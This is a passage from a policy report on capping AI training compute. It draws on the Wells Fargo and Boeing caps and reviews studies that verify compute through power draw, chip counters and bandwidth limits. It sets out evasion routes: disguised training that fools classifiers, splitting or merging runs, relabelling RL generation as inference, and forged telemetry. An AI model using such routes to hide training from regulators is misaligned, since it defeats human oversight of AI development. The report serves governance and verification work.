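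*Did the paycheck protection program hit the target?* (Granja, Makridis and colleagues, 2022) compares each bank's share of the program's loans with its usual share of small business lending. Wells Fargo held 4.30% of the country's small business loans by number at the end of 2019, but made 0.066% of the loans in the program's first round, which ended on April 16, 2020. The study attributes the gap to the asset cap.

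The design cannot show how much of the shortfall the cap caused. Granja and colleagues scored about 5,200 banks on a scale from −0.5, for a bank that made no loans under the program, to 0.5. Using a separate term for Wells Fargo, they estimated that its score was 0.42 to 0.55 lower than its staffing, experience with government lending and other characteristics would predict. But that term captures everything unusual about Wells Fargo, not just the cap. Bank of America and Citibank, which had no asset cap, scored −0.45 and −0.46, almost as low as Wells Fargo's −0.49. Banks under formal enforcement orders also needed separate approval to join the program, which could have delayed Wells Fargo even without a cap.

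The shortfall in the number of loans was mostly temporary. Over both rounds, Wells Fargo made 4.14% of the loans, close to its usual share. By value, its share was 2.08%, compared with 6.50% of ordinary small business lending.

Estimates of the cap's cost to the bank are rougher. Bloomberg calculated in August 2020 that Wells Fargo had missed out on about $4 billion in profits, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020). Between the end of 2017 and early 2025, other large American banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% while Wells Fargo's barely changed, according to Risk Quantum's *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. Neither figure isolates the cap's effect, because a bank recovering from several scandals might have grown more slowly than its competitors anyway.

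Better evidence about customers comes from much smaller banks. A 1995 reform introduced a two-tier review of how banks served their communities, split at $250 million in assets, and some banks deliberately stayed below that line. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) compares how banks near the line changed after the reform with how other banks changed, a method called difference-in-differences. The banks near the line slowed their growth, especially in real estate and business loans. They also rejected more applicants in low- and moderate-income areas, and other banks did not make up the difference. Unlike Wells Fargo, these banks chose to limit their size, but the study gives a reason to ask which customers a capped company turns away. An operator with a cap on its total computing might keep its most profitable tenants and drop a university.

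### Seven years to meet the conditions

The cap had no expiry date. Within 60 days, Wells Fargo had to submit plans to improve its board's oversight and its risk management. Once the Fed accepted the plans, the bank had to carry them out and have an outside expert review the results by September 30, 2018. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had to approve the expert and the scope of the review. The cap would end when the Fed notified Wells Fargo in writing that the bank had met the conditions.

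The deadline suggests that the Fed expected the first review within eight months, although the order allowed extensions. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, seven years and four months after imposing it. By then the Fed had made its own assessment of the bank's management and considered the outside reviews.

A second outside review had to establish whether the improvements worked and would last. The cap could be lifted before Wells Fargo finished this review, but the rest of the order could not. The Federal Reserve (2026) terminated the order on March 5, 2026, nine months after the cap ended. During those months, the bank could grow but still had to satisfy the remaining conditions. This arrangement reduces the problem that BaFin had with N26, which lost its strongest motive to improve its controls when its customer limit ended.

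The order set deadlines for the bank but none for the Fed's own decision, and the public learned little about how the work was going. On the cap's fifth anniversary, Campbell and Rocha reported in *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* that the banking analyst Karen Petrou thought calls for more information would probably go unanswered. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much of the cap's seven years was due to the bank's slowness and how much to the regulator's demands.

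### Boeing's monthly limit

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same type. On January 24, the FAA (2024) told Boeing that it would not allow the company to increase 737 MAX production, which limited it to 38 aircraft a month.

Boeing had planned to increase production much faster. The table compares the schedule it had given suppliers, as reported in Oman Observer's *FAA bars Boeing from increasing MAX output but ends partial grounding*, with the dates the FAA approved each rate.

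| Aircraft a month | Boeing's schedule before the limit | FAA approval |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | February 2024 | October 2025 |
| 47 | August 2024 | May 2026 |
| 52 | February 2025 | none yet; Boeing aims for late 2027 |
| 57 | October 2025 | none yet |

The limit probably caused only part of this delay. Boeing's output in 2024 fell well below 38 a month while it dealt with investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. It did not reach 38 until the second quarter of 2025, so for more than a year Boeing built fewer aircraft than the FAA allowed.

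The same thing happened at the next stage. According to Centre for Aviation's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9* (2026), Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said production was "not stable yet" at 47 a month, four months after the company got approval to build at that rate. In October 2026, he postponed stable production at 47 a month to 2027, according to Centre for Aviation's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026).

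Boeing's compliance is therefore weak evidence that companies obey output caps, because for much of the period it could not have exceeded this one. The cap may still have helped by removing a reason for managers to rush towards 42 aircraft a month while the factory was struggling at lower rates. A regulator of compute clusters should be equally careful about an operator whose tenants rarely train large models, because several years without a violation would be weak evidence of what the operator would do if a tenant asked for a run above the cap.

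### Inspectors on the factory floor

The FAA could count Boeing's aircraft without relying on the company's accounts. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, and for several years the FAA issued these certificates for the 737 MAX itself. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of them on alternating weeks so that FAA inspectors could spend more time watching aircraft being built (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data showing consistent quality, it let Boeing issue all of them again in July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

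Deciding whether the factory can safely go faster is the harder job. FAA inspectors work inside Boeing's plants and stayed there during the government shutdown of October 2025. That month the FAA approved the increase to 42 planes a month, and Boeing said it had prepared by using performance goals set with the agency, according to Newsday. Among other measures, the company tracks rework, the time spent correcting faulty work. For the increase to 47, the inspectors reviewed the production lines again and finished with what Boeing calls a "capstone review".

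Boeing tested its production system at 47 aircraft a month before the final review began, according to AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says*, which does not explain how the company did this under a limit of 42. A cap that allows such tests should state how long they may last and whether their output counts toward the limit. Otherwise, a company could call ordinary production a test.

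New equipment needs its own approval. Boeing has added a fourth 737 line in Everett, Washington. In *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in late November that the FAA still had to audit the line before Boeing could start deliveries from it and speed up production. A cluster operator under a cap could similarly need approval before connecting a new hall of chips. Otherwise, it could pass every inspection in the old hall while doing the restricted work in the new one.

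### Which quantity to cap

Wells Fargo's cap applied to a stock, the amount the bank held at a given time, while Boeing's applies to a flow, the amount the company produces in a given period. A regulator could cap either for a compute cluster, by limiting the number of chips available for training or the FLOP used for training each month. A training-run cap instead limits the size of each run but not the number of runs, as if the FAA had restricted the size of Boeing's aircraft but not how many it could build.

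The table shows how much training each kind of cap would allow on the example cluster in a year.

| Cap | Largest single run possible in a year | Total training possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 5,000 of the 20,000 chips may train (stock) | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP of training a month (flow) | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
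| 10^25 FLOP per run | 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 25 runs |

A developer could pass 10^26 FLOP under the monthly limit by putting ten months' allowance into one model. The chip limit slows a large run but doesn't prevent it. Of the three, only the per-run cap reliably limits the largest model, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of training.

The choice of cap should therefore depend on why the regulator is intervening. If an operator has grown too fast for its safety staff, a monthly limit or a chip limit gives those staff less to supervise, as the limits on Wells Fargo and Boeing did. If the regulator fears what a very large model could do, it needs a per-run cap. It could also combine the two kinds of limit, for example by allowing four runs a year of up to 10^25 FLOP each.

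A per-run cap on its own would encourage developers to reorganize their work within the rules. A developer that could no longer train one model with 10^26 FLOP might train ten specialized models with 10^25 each, or use the spare chips for experiments that make its next capped run more effective. It might also choose runs just below the cap, as some small banks kept their assets just below $250 million. If many runs finish at 98% of the cap, a measurement error of a few percent could make a compliant run appear to be over the cap, or hide a violation, so the regulator should decide in advance how to treat a run that might be slightly over.

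### Averages and changing value

Averaging suited the Wells Fargo cap because a bank cannot fully control its size from day to day. The Fed was also concerned with long-term growth, so a few weeks above the cap did little harm. A regulator could average a monthly training limit over more than one month for similar reasons, but the period would have to be short. Over two quarters, the averaging period the Fed used, the example cluster can deliver about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than enough for a complete training run of 10^26 FLOP.

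The regulator cares about any single large run, so a per-run cap has to apply to the maximum, not the average. Ten runs can average 10^25 FLOP even if one of them uses 9 × 10^25 and the other nine share the remaining 10^25.

Wells Fargo's cap was a fixed number of dollars, so inflation made it tighter every year, whereas a cap in FLOP becomes looser as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues estimate, 10^25 FLOP would achieve seven years from now what takes about 2 × 10^28 FLOP today. Nobody knows whether that rate will continue, but a training-run cap that lasted as long as Wells Fargo's would probably need several revisions.

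### When the cap should end

An operator can plan around a cap with a fixed end date, but it can also wait for that date without fixing anything. Conditions for release give the operator a reason to act, but a cautious or slow regulator can then keep the cap in place for years. An order for a cluster could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to answer each request for release within a set time, such as 60 days, and to list any conditions still unmet.

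The FAA's gradual approach also let it see how the factory performed at one rate before approving the next, rather than choose between keeping the limit at 38 and removing it entirely. A regulator could raise a training-run cap from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the same way, after inspecting how the operator supervised its runs at the lower level. This would work best for a cap imposed because of an operator's poor controls. If the regulator imposed the cap because it feared large models in general, one operator's good behavior would be no reason to raise it.

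### What counts as one training run

A cap of 10^25 FLOP per run would do little to limit a model's total training compute if each restart from a saved model counted as a new run. The developer could train for about two weeks on the example cluster, declare the run finished, and load the saved model into a "new" run the next morning. After ten such runs, or about 145 days, it would have a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and no single run would have exceeded the cap.

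The rule should therefore count by model instead of by session. A model's total would include every operation that helped produce its current parameters, regardless of who performed it or on which cluster. A developer that continues training an existing model would start from that model's total. Before allowing the job to begin, the operator would have to ask where the starting model came from, and the verifier would need to see the answer.

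This rule is harder to apply to fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task with comparatively little extra training. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B and has already released it. Under a cumulative cap of 10^25 FLOP, a tenant could not fine-tune the model at all, though anyone could run it. That would burden many harmless users and prevent little, because the large model already exists. But if the rule ignored the original training, a tenant could add almost 10^25 FLOP to a model already well above the cap.

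A reasonable compromise would be to allow a small amount of further training on models released before the cap took effect. If the allowance were 1% of the original training compute, Llama 3.1-405B could receive another 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 13 hours on the whole example cluster. That is enough for extensive fine-tuning but not for a substantially larger training effort. The allowance would have to apply to the combined total of all later training on the same copy of the model, because otherwise a developer could add 1% a hundred times and double the original compute.

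Reinforcement learning raises the question of which operations count as training. In a common form, the model writes many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is technically inference. Suppose the model writes ten tokens for every one that the developer trains on, and that each token takes 2 operations per parameter to write and 6 to train on. Writing then takes 20 operations for every 6 of training, so a rule that counted only changes to the parameters would leave out 77% of the computing.

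The FRONTIER Act counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards its 10^26 threshold, but a cap should also state that it counts the compute used to generate answers for training, including answers the developer discards, and text that one model writes to train another. Otherwise, a developer could move most of its reinforcement learning into a separate job and call it inference. The cap should not count answers generated for ordinary users, even though the chips perform the same operations, because a popular chatbot would then use up its developer's training allowance.

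Developers can also merge models by combining their parameters, for instance by averaging them. Averaging four models the size of Llama 3.1-405B takes a few trillion operations, which a single modern chip could perform in well under a second if memory speed were no obstacle. Measuring compute would not distinguish the merge from ordinary work. Under a rule that counted only the merge itself, the new model's total compute would be almost zero.

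Adding up the parents' totals solves this problem but can count the same training several times. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes four copies, and trains each copy on different material with another 2 × 10^24. Each copy's total is 8 × 10^24, below a cap of 10^25. The four totals add up to 3.2 × 10^25, which counts the base model's training four times. Counting it once gives 6 × 10^24 + 4 × (2 × 10^24) = 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the merged model still exceeds the cap.

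Even the corrected total may overstate what the merged model can do, because training four copies separately is not the same as training one model for four times as long. The regulator could accept that error to keep the rule simple, or let a developer apply for permission to merge models and test the result. Either way, the rule has to prohibit the merge, because each of the four training jobs was legal when it ran.

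Training that contributed nothing to the final model is the easiest case to decide. When a run goes wrong, engineers often return to an earlier saved version and discard the work done since. Those operations did not shape the model, so they should not count towards its cap. But they still appear in the operator's record of chips and hours, which can make an honest developer's declared total look too low. The developer should log each restart when it happens, along with the saved version it returned to, so that it cannot later label useful training as discarded.

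## Measuring whether a cluster keeps to a cap on training runs

Even if a cap defines a run carefully, the verifier needs evidence that does not come from the developer's own logs. Five studies from 2026 test whether physical measurements, mostly of electricity use, could provide it.

Four of them are about workload classification, which means determining whether chips are training at all. The fifth is about how much computing a power meter could miss. A verifier needs both kinds of information to check a cap, because knowing that 5,000 chips are training isn't enough to work out how much computing has gone into the model, and an energy total doesn't show what the energy was used for.

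### Why training has a rhythm

When thousands of chips train one model, each chip processes its share of a batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine these results, called gradients. No chip can start the next batch until the slowest has finished, so the whole cluster alternates between computing and communicating, and its power draw rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements. In the model, the cycle repeats about once a second, computing takes 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% while the chips communicate.

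Inference has no shared cycle of this kind. Software that serves a model to many users adds and removes requests at every step, so power fluctuates at many speeds at once.

Training also uses more energy than inference on the same text, because it takes about three times as many operations per token. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a developer can move this energy use around but cannot train the model without it.

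Training leaves a pattern in the power draw of even a single chip. At the end of each training step, the chip updates the model's parameters. This update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

### Counters inside the chip

The measurements closest to the computing come from the chip itself. Rahman and Tajdari take readings once a second from nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide. The counters report how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flow in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Reading them does not measurably slow the chip or expose a tenant's code, data or model.

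The two researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, including 421 that they disguised, and inference for 352. The remaining 185 included physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then built a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 400.

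From 30 seconds of readings, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly labeled 98.9% of training and mislabeled 3.1% of other work as training. When the researchers built it using data from eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work was above 99% every time.

Disguised training was harder to recognize. The classifier's accuracy averaged 92.2% on kinds of disguise it had not seen before, and ranged from 43 to 87% in the hardest cases, where the researchers assumed that the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Accuracy was 99.6% or higher for several chips working together. Those results matter more for a cap, because a run near 10^25 FLOP needs many chips, although the tests used no more than eight at a time.

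False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. If the classifier mistook 3.1% of readings from non-training chips for training, about 600 chips in the example cluster of 20,000 would appear to be training at any moment, even if none were. A regulator could require stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but would then miss more training. It would do better to look for large groups of chips that the classifier flags together for hours.

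The verifier can also use those flags to calculate an upper limit on the size of a run. Suppose the classifier flags 5,000 chips for 20 days. At peak speed, they could have performed at most 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so that work alone cannot have exceeded a cap of 10^25 FLOP. After 24 days it could have, and the verifier would need to ask which models the chips were training and how much training those models had already received.

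All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. An operator controls the software that collects them and could report false ones, and a better classifier would not solve that. Other researchers have therefore tried sensors outside the chip.

### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. The coil detects changes in the current by sensing the magnetic field around the cable, so it needs no connection to the chip's software. It took ten million readings a second, for five seconds at a time.

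They collected 1,610 of these five-second traces. The 930 ordinary ones covered 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and 680 came from disguised training. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, so a verifier could probably use much cheaper recording equipment.

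The classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises, even though it had not seen the one it was being tested on. Under the fourth it caught 48 to 88%, and an additional rule raised that to at least 98%. The researchers calibrated the rule on recordings from the same chip, so it might do less well elsewhere. (They compare their results with a 98.2% average for the counters against unseen disguises. That figure is Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy across all their recordings, and the comparable average is 92.2%.)

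Disguising a run also slowed training by 28 to 69%. If those slowdowns held at scale, a 10^26 FLOP run that normally takes 145 days on the example cluster would take between 202 and 472 days. The extra time would give inspectors more chances to notice the run and make hiding it less attractive to a developer racing competitors.

In the second probe study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200 doing the work its operator had declared, which was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. He then set the monitor to flag anything that looked different. Unlike a classifier taught to recognize training, this method needs no examples of training, so the verifier does not have to guess how somebody might disguise it.

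Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. On the test day he hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188 with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The monitored chip produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would need to combine readings from many chips before sending anyone to investigate. The rate is uncertain because the chip was idle for most of that time and did only 29 minutes of declared inference.

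The initial recordings are the weak point of this method. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A verifier would notice that immediately, but with a different gap in the recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Recordings contaminated with training could cause the same failure.

Inspectors should therefore witness the recordings and spread them over several days. In one check, a monitor based on a few minutes from one day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. Inspectors should also test the monitor regularly with training they start themselves. In such a test, the working monitor flagged all of the ordinary training, while one of the blinded monitors flagged only 0.17%. Testing with ordinary training alone is not enough, because some blinded monitors still flagged it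 but missed hidden training.

An alarm from this monitor means that the work was undeclared, but doesn't establish that it was training. The monitor was in alarm almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work. It is therefore most useful where a rule reserves certain chips for inference, such as a limit that allows training on only 5,000 of 20,000 chips. If the operator may train smaller models on the same chips, the recordings have to include that training, and a run above the cap might look much like it.

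Each study used one chip, and Kimpson's language model had only 168 million parameters. An inspector would not necessarily need a probe on every chip in a cluster. If a run uses half the chips, the chance that 20 randomly placed probes all miss those chips is about one in a million. That figure holds only if the operator does not know or influence where the probes go, and if a probe recognizes training whenever its chip is part of the run.

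### A meter for the whole building

A single meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install and guard than thousands of probes, but its signal would be less distinct because it would measure the combined load of every job in the building. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether the cycle of a large training run would still be visible. They used only simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real facility.

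Faults, congestion and temperature make a real training run speed up and slow down, so looking for a fixed rhythm does not work well. The researchers instead used a Viterbi tracker, which scientists use in sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow a faint tone whose pitch drifts. The tracker cuts five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly power fluctuates at each frequency in each frame. It then searches for the highest-scoring path through the frames. A path gains points when its frequency stands out from the others in the frame, and loses a point for every 0.0625 cycles per second it moves between frames. A training run produces one strong, slowly moving path, while inference produces only scattered peaks.

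With the threshold set so that 1% of inference windows triggered a false alarm, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted widely. A simpler test designed for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

The meter can be fairly basic, but it needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An ordinary billing meter that records one total every 15 minutes would be useless for this.

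A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window still means about three false alarms a day. To avoid them, the researchers combined evidence over time. For each window they calculated p, roughly the share of inference windows that score at least as high, and converted it into a weight:

e = 1 / (2√p)

The test multiplies the weights together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that only 1% of inference windows would match has a weight of 5, so five in a row are enough to raise an alarm. A typical inference window, with p at 0.5, has a weight of about 0.7 and lowers the product. In theory, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a compliant facility stays below one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In simulation, the test raised three false alarms in 2,000 days of compliant work, which is consistent with that limit.

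The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of those runs over a day. For nearly all of the other 13%, the evidence was not accumulating, so another week of monitoring would not have helped. A regulator should therefore not assume that every hidden run will eventually be detected.

That disguise also required more computing. When Kimpson and colleagues tested it on a language model of only 30 million parameters, the developer needed 93% more to reach the same result. If the same held for large models, a model that normally takes 10^25 FLOP would need about 1.9 × 10^25, and the example cluster would take 28 days to train it instead of 14.5. But the increase may be quite different at that scale.

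The tracker may miss training runs for very large models, because it searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the same institute as the draft treaty, calculates that each training step of Llama 3.1-405B took about 6.2 seconds, or 0.16 cycles a second, which is below that range. Shorter patterns within each step might still fall inside the range, and the verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms, but nobody has yet tested the method on power data from such a run.

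Compliant facilities could also trigger the tracker, because some inference jobs repeat at regular intervals. Data centers sometimes install energy storage to protect the electricity grid from sudden swings, and a large enough store could flatten the signal before it reached the meter. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself.

The tracker detects a rhythm and not the size of a run, which is its most important limitation for checking a cap. An operator that is allowed to train up to 10^25 FLOP will trigger it with a permitted run, so the verifier then has to establish how much computing the run used.

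### How much computing a power meter could miss

Every operation uses some energy, so total energy use ought to limit how much computing took place. The same three researchers worked out how tight that limit is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the energy that a machine uses over some period:

E = r × C + q × H + E₀

E is the total energy. C is the number of operations the operator declared, and r is the average energy per declared operation. H is the number of undeclared operations, and q is the average energy per undeclared operation. E₀ is overhead, the energy used for idling, cooling and everything else apart from computing.

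The verifier measures E, and it knows C if the declared work really ran. It does not know the exact values of r, q or the overhead E₀. The energy per operation depends on the precision and values of the numbers the chip is multiplying and on the chip's voltage, none of which a power meter can measure. Experiments can establish only a range for each of r, q and E₀. Let Δr and ΔE₀ be the widths of the ranges for r and E₀.

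An honest operator might have had the highest possible energy per operation and the highest overhead, so the verifier cannot object to a total as large as that. If the declared work actually had the lowest of both, the unexplained energy could be as much as Δr × C + ΔE₀. Undeclared operations could have used it. To find the largest possible number of them, divide by the lowest plausible energy per undeclared operation, which q stands for from here on:

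H ≤ (Δr × C + ΔE₀) / q

It is easier to compare machines if the result is a share of their capacity. Let M be the most operations of the declared kind that the machine could perform in the period, h the declared share of that capacity (C / M), and β the undeclared share (H / M). Dividing both sides by M gives:

β ≤ h × Δr / q + ΔE₀ / (q × M)

Undeclared work also needs time on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the undeclared operations can run γ times as fast as the declared ones, then:

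β ≤ (1 − h) × γ

The smaller of the two limits applies. As the operator declares more work, the energy limit rises because the total energy needed for that work is more uncertain, and the time limit falls because less of the machine is free. The worst case for the verifier is therefore the amount of declared work at which the two limits are equal.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the ranges on the Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. Declared operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so Δr was 1.09. The lowest value for q was 0.51. Overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts, which adds 0.26 to the energy limit. The chip can perform some low-precision operations at twice the declared speed, so γ was 2. The energy limit is therefore 2.14 × h + 0.26, and the time limit is 2 × (1 − h). The two limits are equal when h is 0.42, which makes β 1.16.

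In the worst case, then, the meter cannot rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the undeclared operations may be of a faster kind. It is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes the least helpful value for every unknown, and perhaps no real run could combine them all. On another A100, the researchers ran undeclared work equal to 41% of capacity while keeping total energy within the range they would have accepted from an honest run.

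The table converts these shares into time on the example cluster. At peak speed, the cluster's 20,000 chips can perform 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Undeclared share of peak capacity (β) | Days for undeclared work to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work: worst case | 1.16 | 5 |
| The same: demonstrated | 0.41 | 14 |
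| Also re-runs the declared work, and knows the chips' clock speed | 0.34 | 17 |
| Also assumes undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as two language-model workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 | 82 |
| Also rules out the low overhead of a cold, unused chip | 0.059 | 98 |

These times are extrapolated from individual A100s to a cluster of newer chips. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to a whole facility, where the operator could spread declared work over the machines in many ways. They also took their readings from the chips' built-in energy counter. An external meter would also count the energy used for cooling and power conversion, which would make the overhead less certain and the bound looser.

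The demonstrated gap of 0.41 is nevertheless discouraging, because it could contain about as much computing as the example cluster normally delivers. At its normal 40% utilization, the cluster needs 14.5 days to complete a 10^25 FLOP run if it does nothing else.

The real danger may well be smaller, because the 1.16 and 0.41 figures count low-precision integer operations, which the researchers do not consider a practical way to train a leading model from scratch. If the undeclared work has to use the 16-bit numbers that developers normally train with, the worst case falls to 0.66, or 0.23 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work. At these rates, undeclared work on the example cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 9 and 25 days, respectively.

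### Re-running declared work

Re-running the operator's declared work is the biggest improvement in the table that a verifier could make on its own. The verifier runs the work on its own hardware and measures the energy used. The range for r then shrinks to whatever difference remains between the verifier's machines and the operator's.

That difference is partly a guess. The researchers found that chips of the same model agreed to within 2 to 3%, and assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation to get the bound of 0.34. With a difference of 0.2, which they suggest for chips from different makers, the bound rises to 0.54. The verifier must also know the clock speed of the operator's chips, because voltage, and therefore energy, varies with it. If the clock speed is unknown, the bound returns to about 1 and re-running helps very little. Kimpson and colleagues note that nobody can yet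 read the clock reliably without the operator's cooperation, although an antenna beside the rack might work.

The last two rows of the table depend on assumptions about the undeclared work and the state of the chip. In particular, the cut from 0.34 to 0.071 would not hold if someone found a useful kind of training that needed less energy per operation than the two workloads the researchers measured. A regulator should not treat 98 days as a guaranteed minimum.

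Re-running also checks that the declared work really ran, which the bound assumes. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of everything its chips have done. The verifier re-runs part of the recorded work and checks whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a violation. If a tenth of the entries in a register are false, a random sample of 30 will include at least one false entry about 96% of the time.

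To repeat a job, though, the verifier needs the tenant's model and training data, which cloud operators promise not to look at. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data center that all parties trust to keep secrets, but they call this "a tall order" between rival countries. It would be easier for a national regulator, which could use its own secure facility, but a leak from that facility would still be very damaging. The intrusion would be hard to justify for most tenants, so the regulator could repeat only those jobs that are large enough to matter or whose power readings don't match the declaration.

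### Slowing the links between groups of chips

A regulator could also make an oversized run impractical instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power readings would be enough against a government determined to cheat, and preferred to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, called pods. Chips within a pod would keep their fast links, but traffic into and out of the pod would be slower.

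The idea relies on training moving far more data into and out of a pod than inference does. At every step of training Llama 3.1-405B, each pod of 128 chips has to send a two-byte gradient for every parameter, about 810 gigabytes in all, and receive as much in return. With a step every 6.2 seconds, this comes to 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. For inference, the pod receives only text. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 chips can read about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

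Methods for training across several sites narrow this gap by exchanging data less often and compressing it. Scher and Thiergart allow for a ten-thousandfold reduction, which brings the training requirement down to 13.1 megabytes a second. They propose an illustrative limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which is enough for text inference but only about a hundredth of that reduced requirement.

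Each pod could still train a model by itself, but its 128 chips would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP at the example cluster's speed and utilization. If the slow links made training across the whole cluster 100 times slower, a 10^25 FLOP run would take about four years instead of 14.5 days. The limit would enforce a cap at that level reasonably well without anyone classifying the work.

Limiting a pod's connection to one megabit a second would also burden legitimate users. Loading Llama 3.1-405B into the pod would take 75 days at that speed, so the operator would need to restore the fast connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to watch what passed through it. Images and video are also much larger than text. A one-megabyte picture would occupy the outgoing connection for eight seconds, during which none of the pod's 128 chips could send anything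 else out of the pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping most pods for text and supervising a few others more closely.

Slowing the connections would most burden developers whose runs are below the cap. A run of 10^24 FLOP is legal under a 10^25 cap and takes the whole example cluster about 35 hours, but it would take more than seven months if confined to one pod. With 1,000 chips in a pod, the same run would take 29 days, but a pod that size could also reach 10^25 in about ten months. It might be sensible to slow the connections only on chips that the operator uses for inference, and to monitor the rest with meters and inspectors.

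The regulator might have to lower the limit if distributed training improves further. Slow connections also do little to restrict the inference that developers use to generate training material, because each pod can run it at full speed. This inference could account for most of the computing behind a new model, and a cap that counts it would need another way to measure it.

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could make the limits workable within two years, mostly with existing technology. They calculated their figures from one published model, and they say a real limit would require detailed discussions with developers.

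### What the verifier has to trust

The methods differ in how much a dishonest operator could interfere with the evidence.

| Method | Evidence so far | What the verifier has to trust or control |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | The chip's readings, the connection that delivers them, and the monitoring software |
| Current probe with a classifier | One H200 | Its own probe |
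| Current probe compared with declared work | One H200 | Its own probe, and honest initial recordings on the operator's chip |
| Facility power meter | Simulation | Its own meter, and the wiring between the meter and the chips |
| Bound from total energy | Individual A100s | Its own meter, and proof that the declared work ran |
| Re-running declared work | Estimated effect on the energy bound | Its own computers, and complete records from the operator |
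| Slow links between pods | Calculation | The network equipment, and the absence of other connections |

Only the built-in counters depend entirely on the operator's hardware. To make these counters reliable, Rahman and Tajdari would require a tamper-resistant way to read the chip, digital signatures on the readings, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. These protections are not yet ready for use against an operator that wants to cheat. For this reason, Gargiulo and Kulp see the external probe as an extra layer of security, though it needs physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

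The counters are more useful for checking the tenants of an honest operator than for checking the operator itself. A tenant normally controls its own programs but not the host system that reads the counters. An operator required to enforce a cap on its tenants could start monitoring them this way without new hardware. To cap the operator's own training, a regulator would need instruments that the operator could not alter, and the license would have to give inspectors the right to install and seal them and to return without notice.

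## Confirmatory action letters and added inspections at two US nuclear plants

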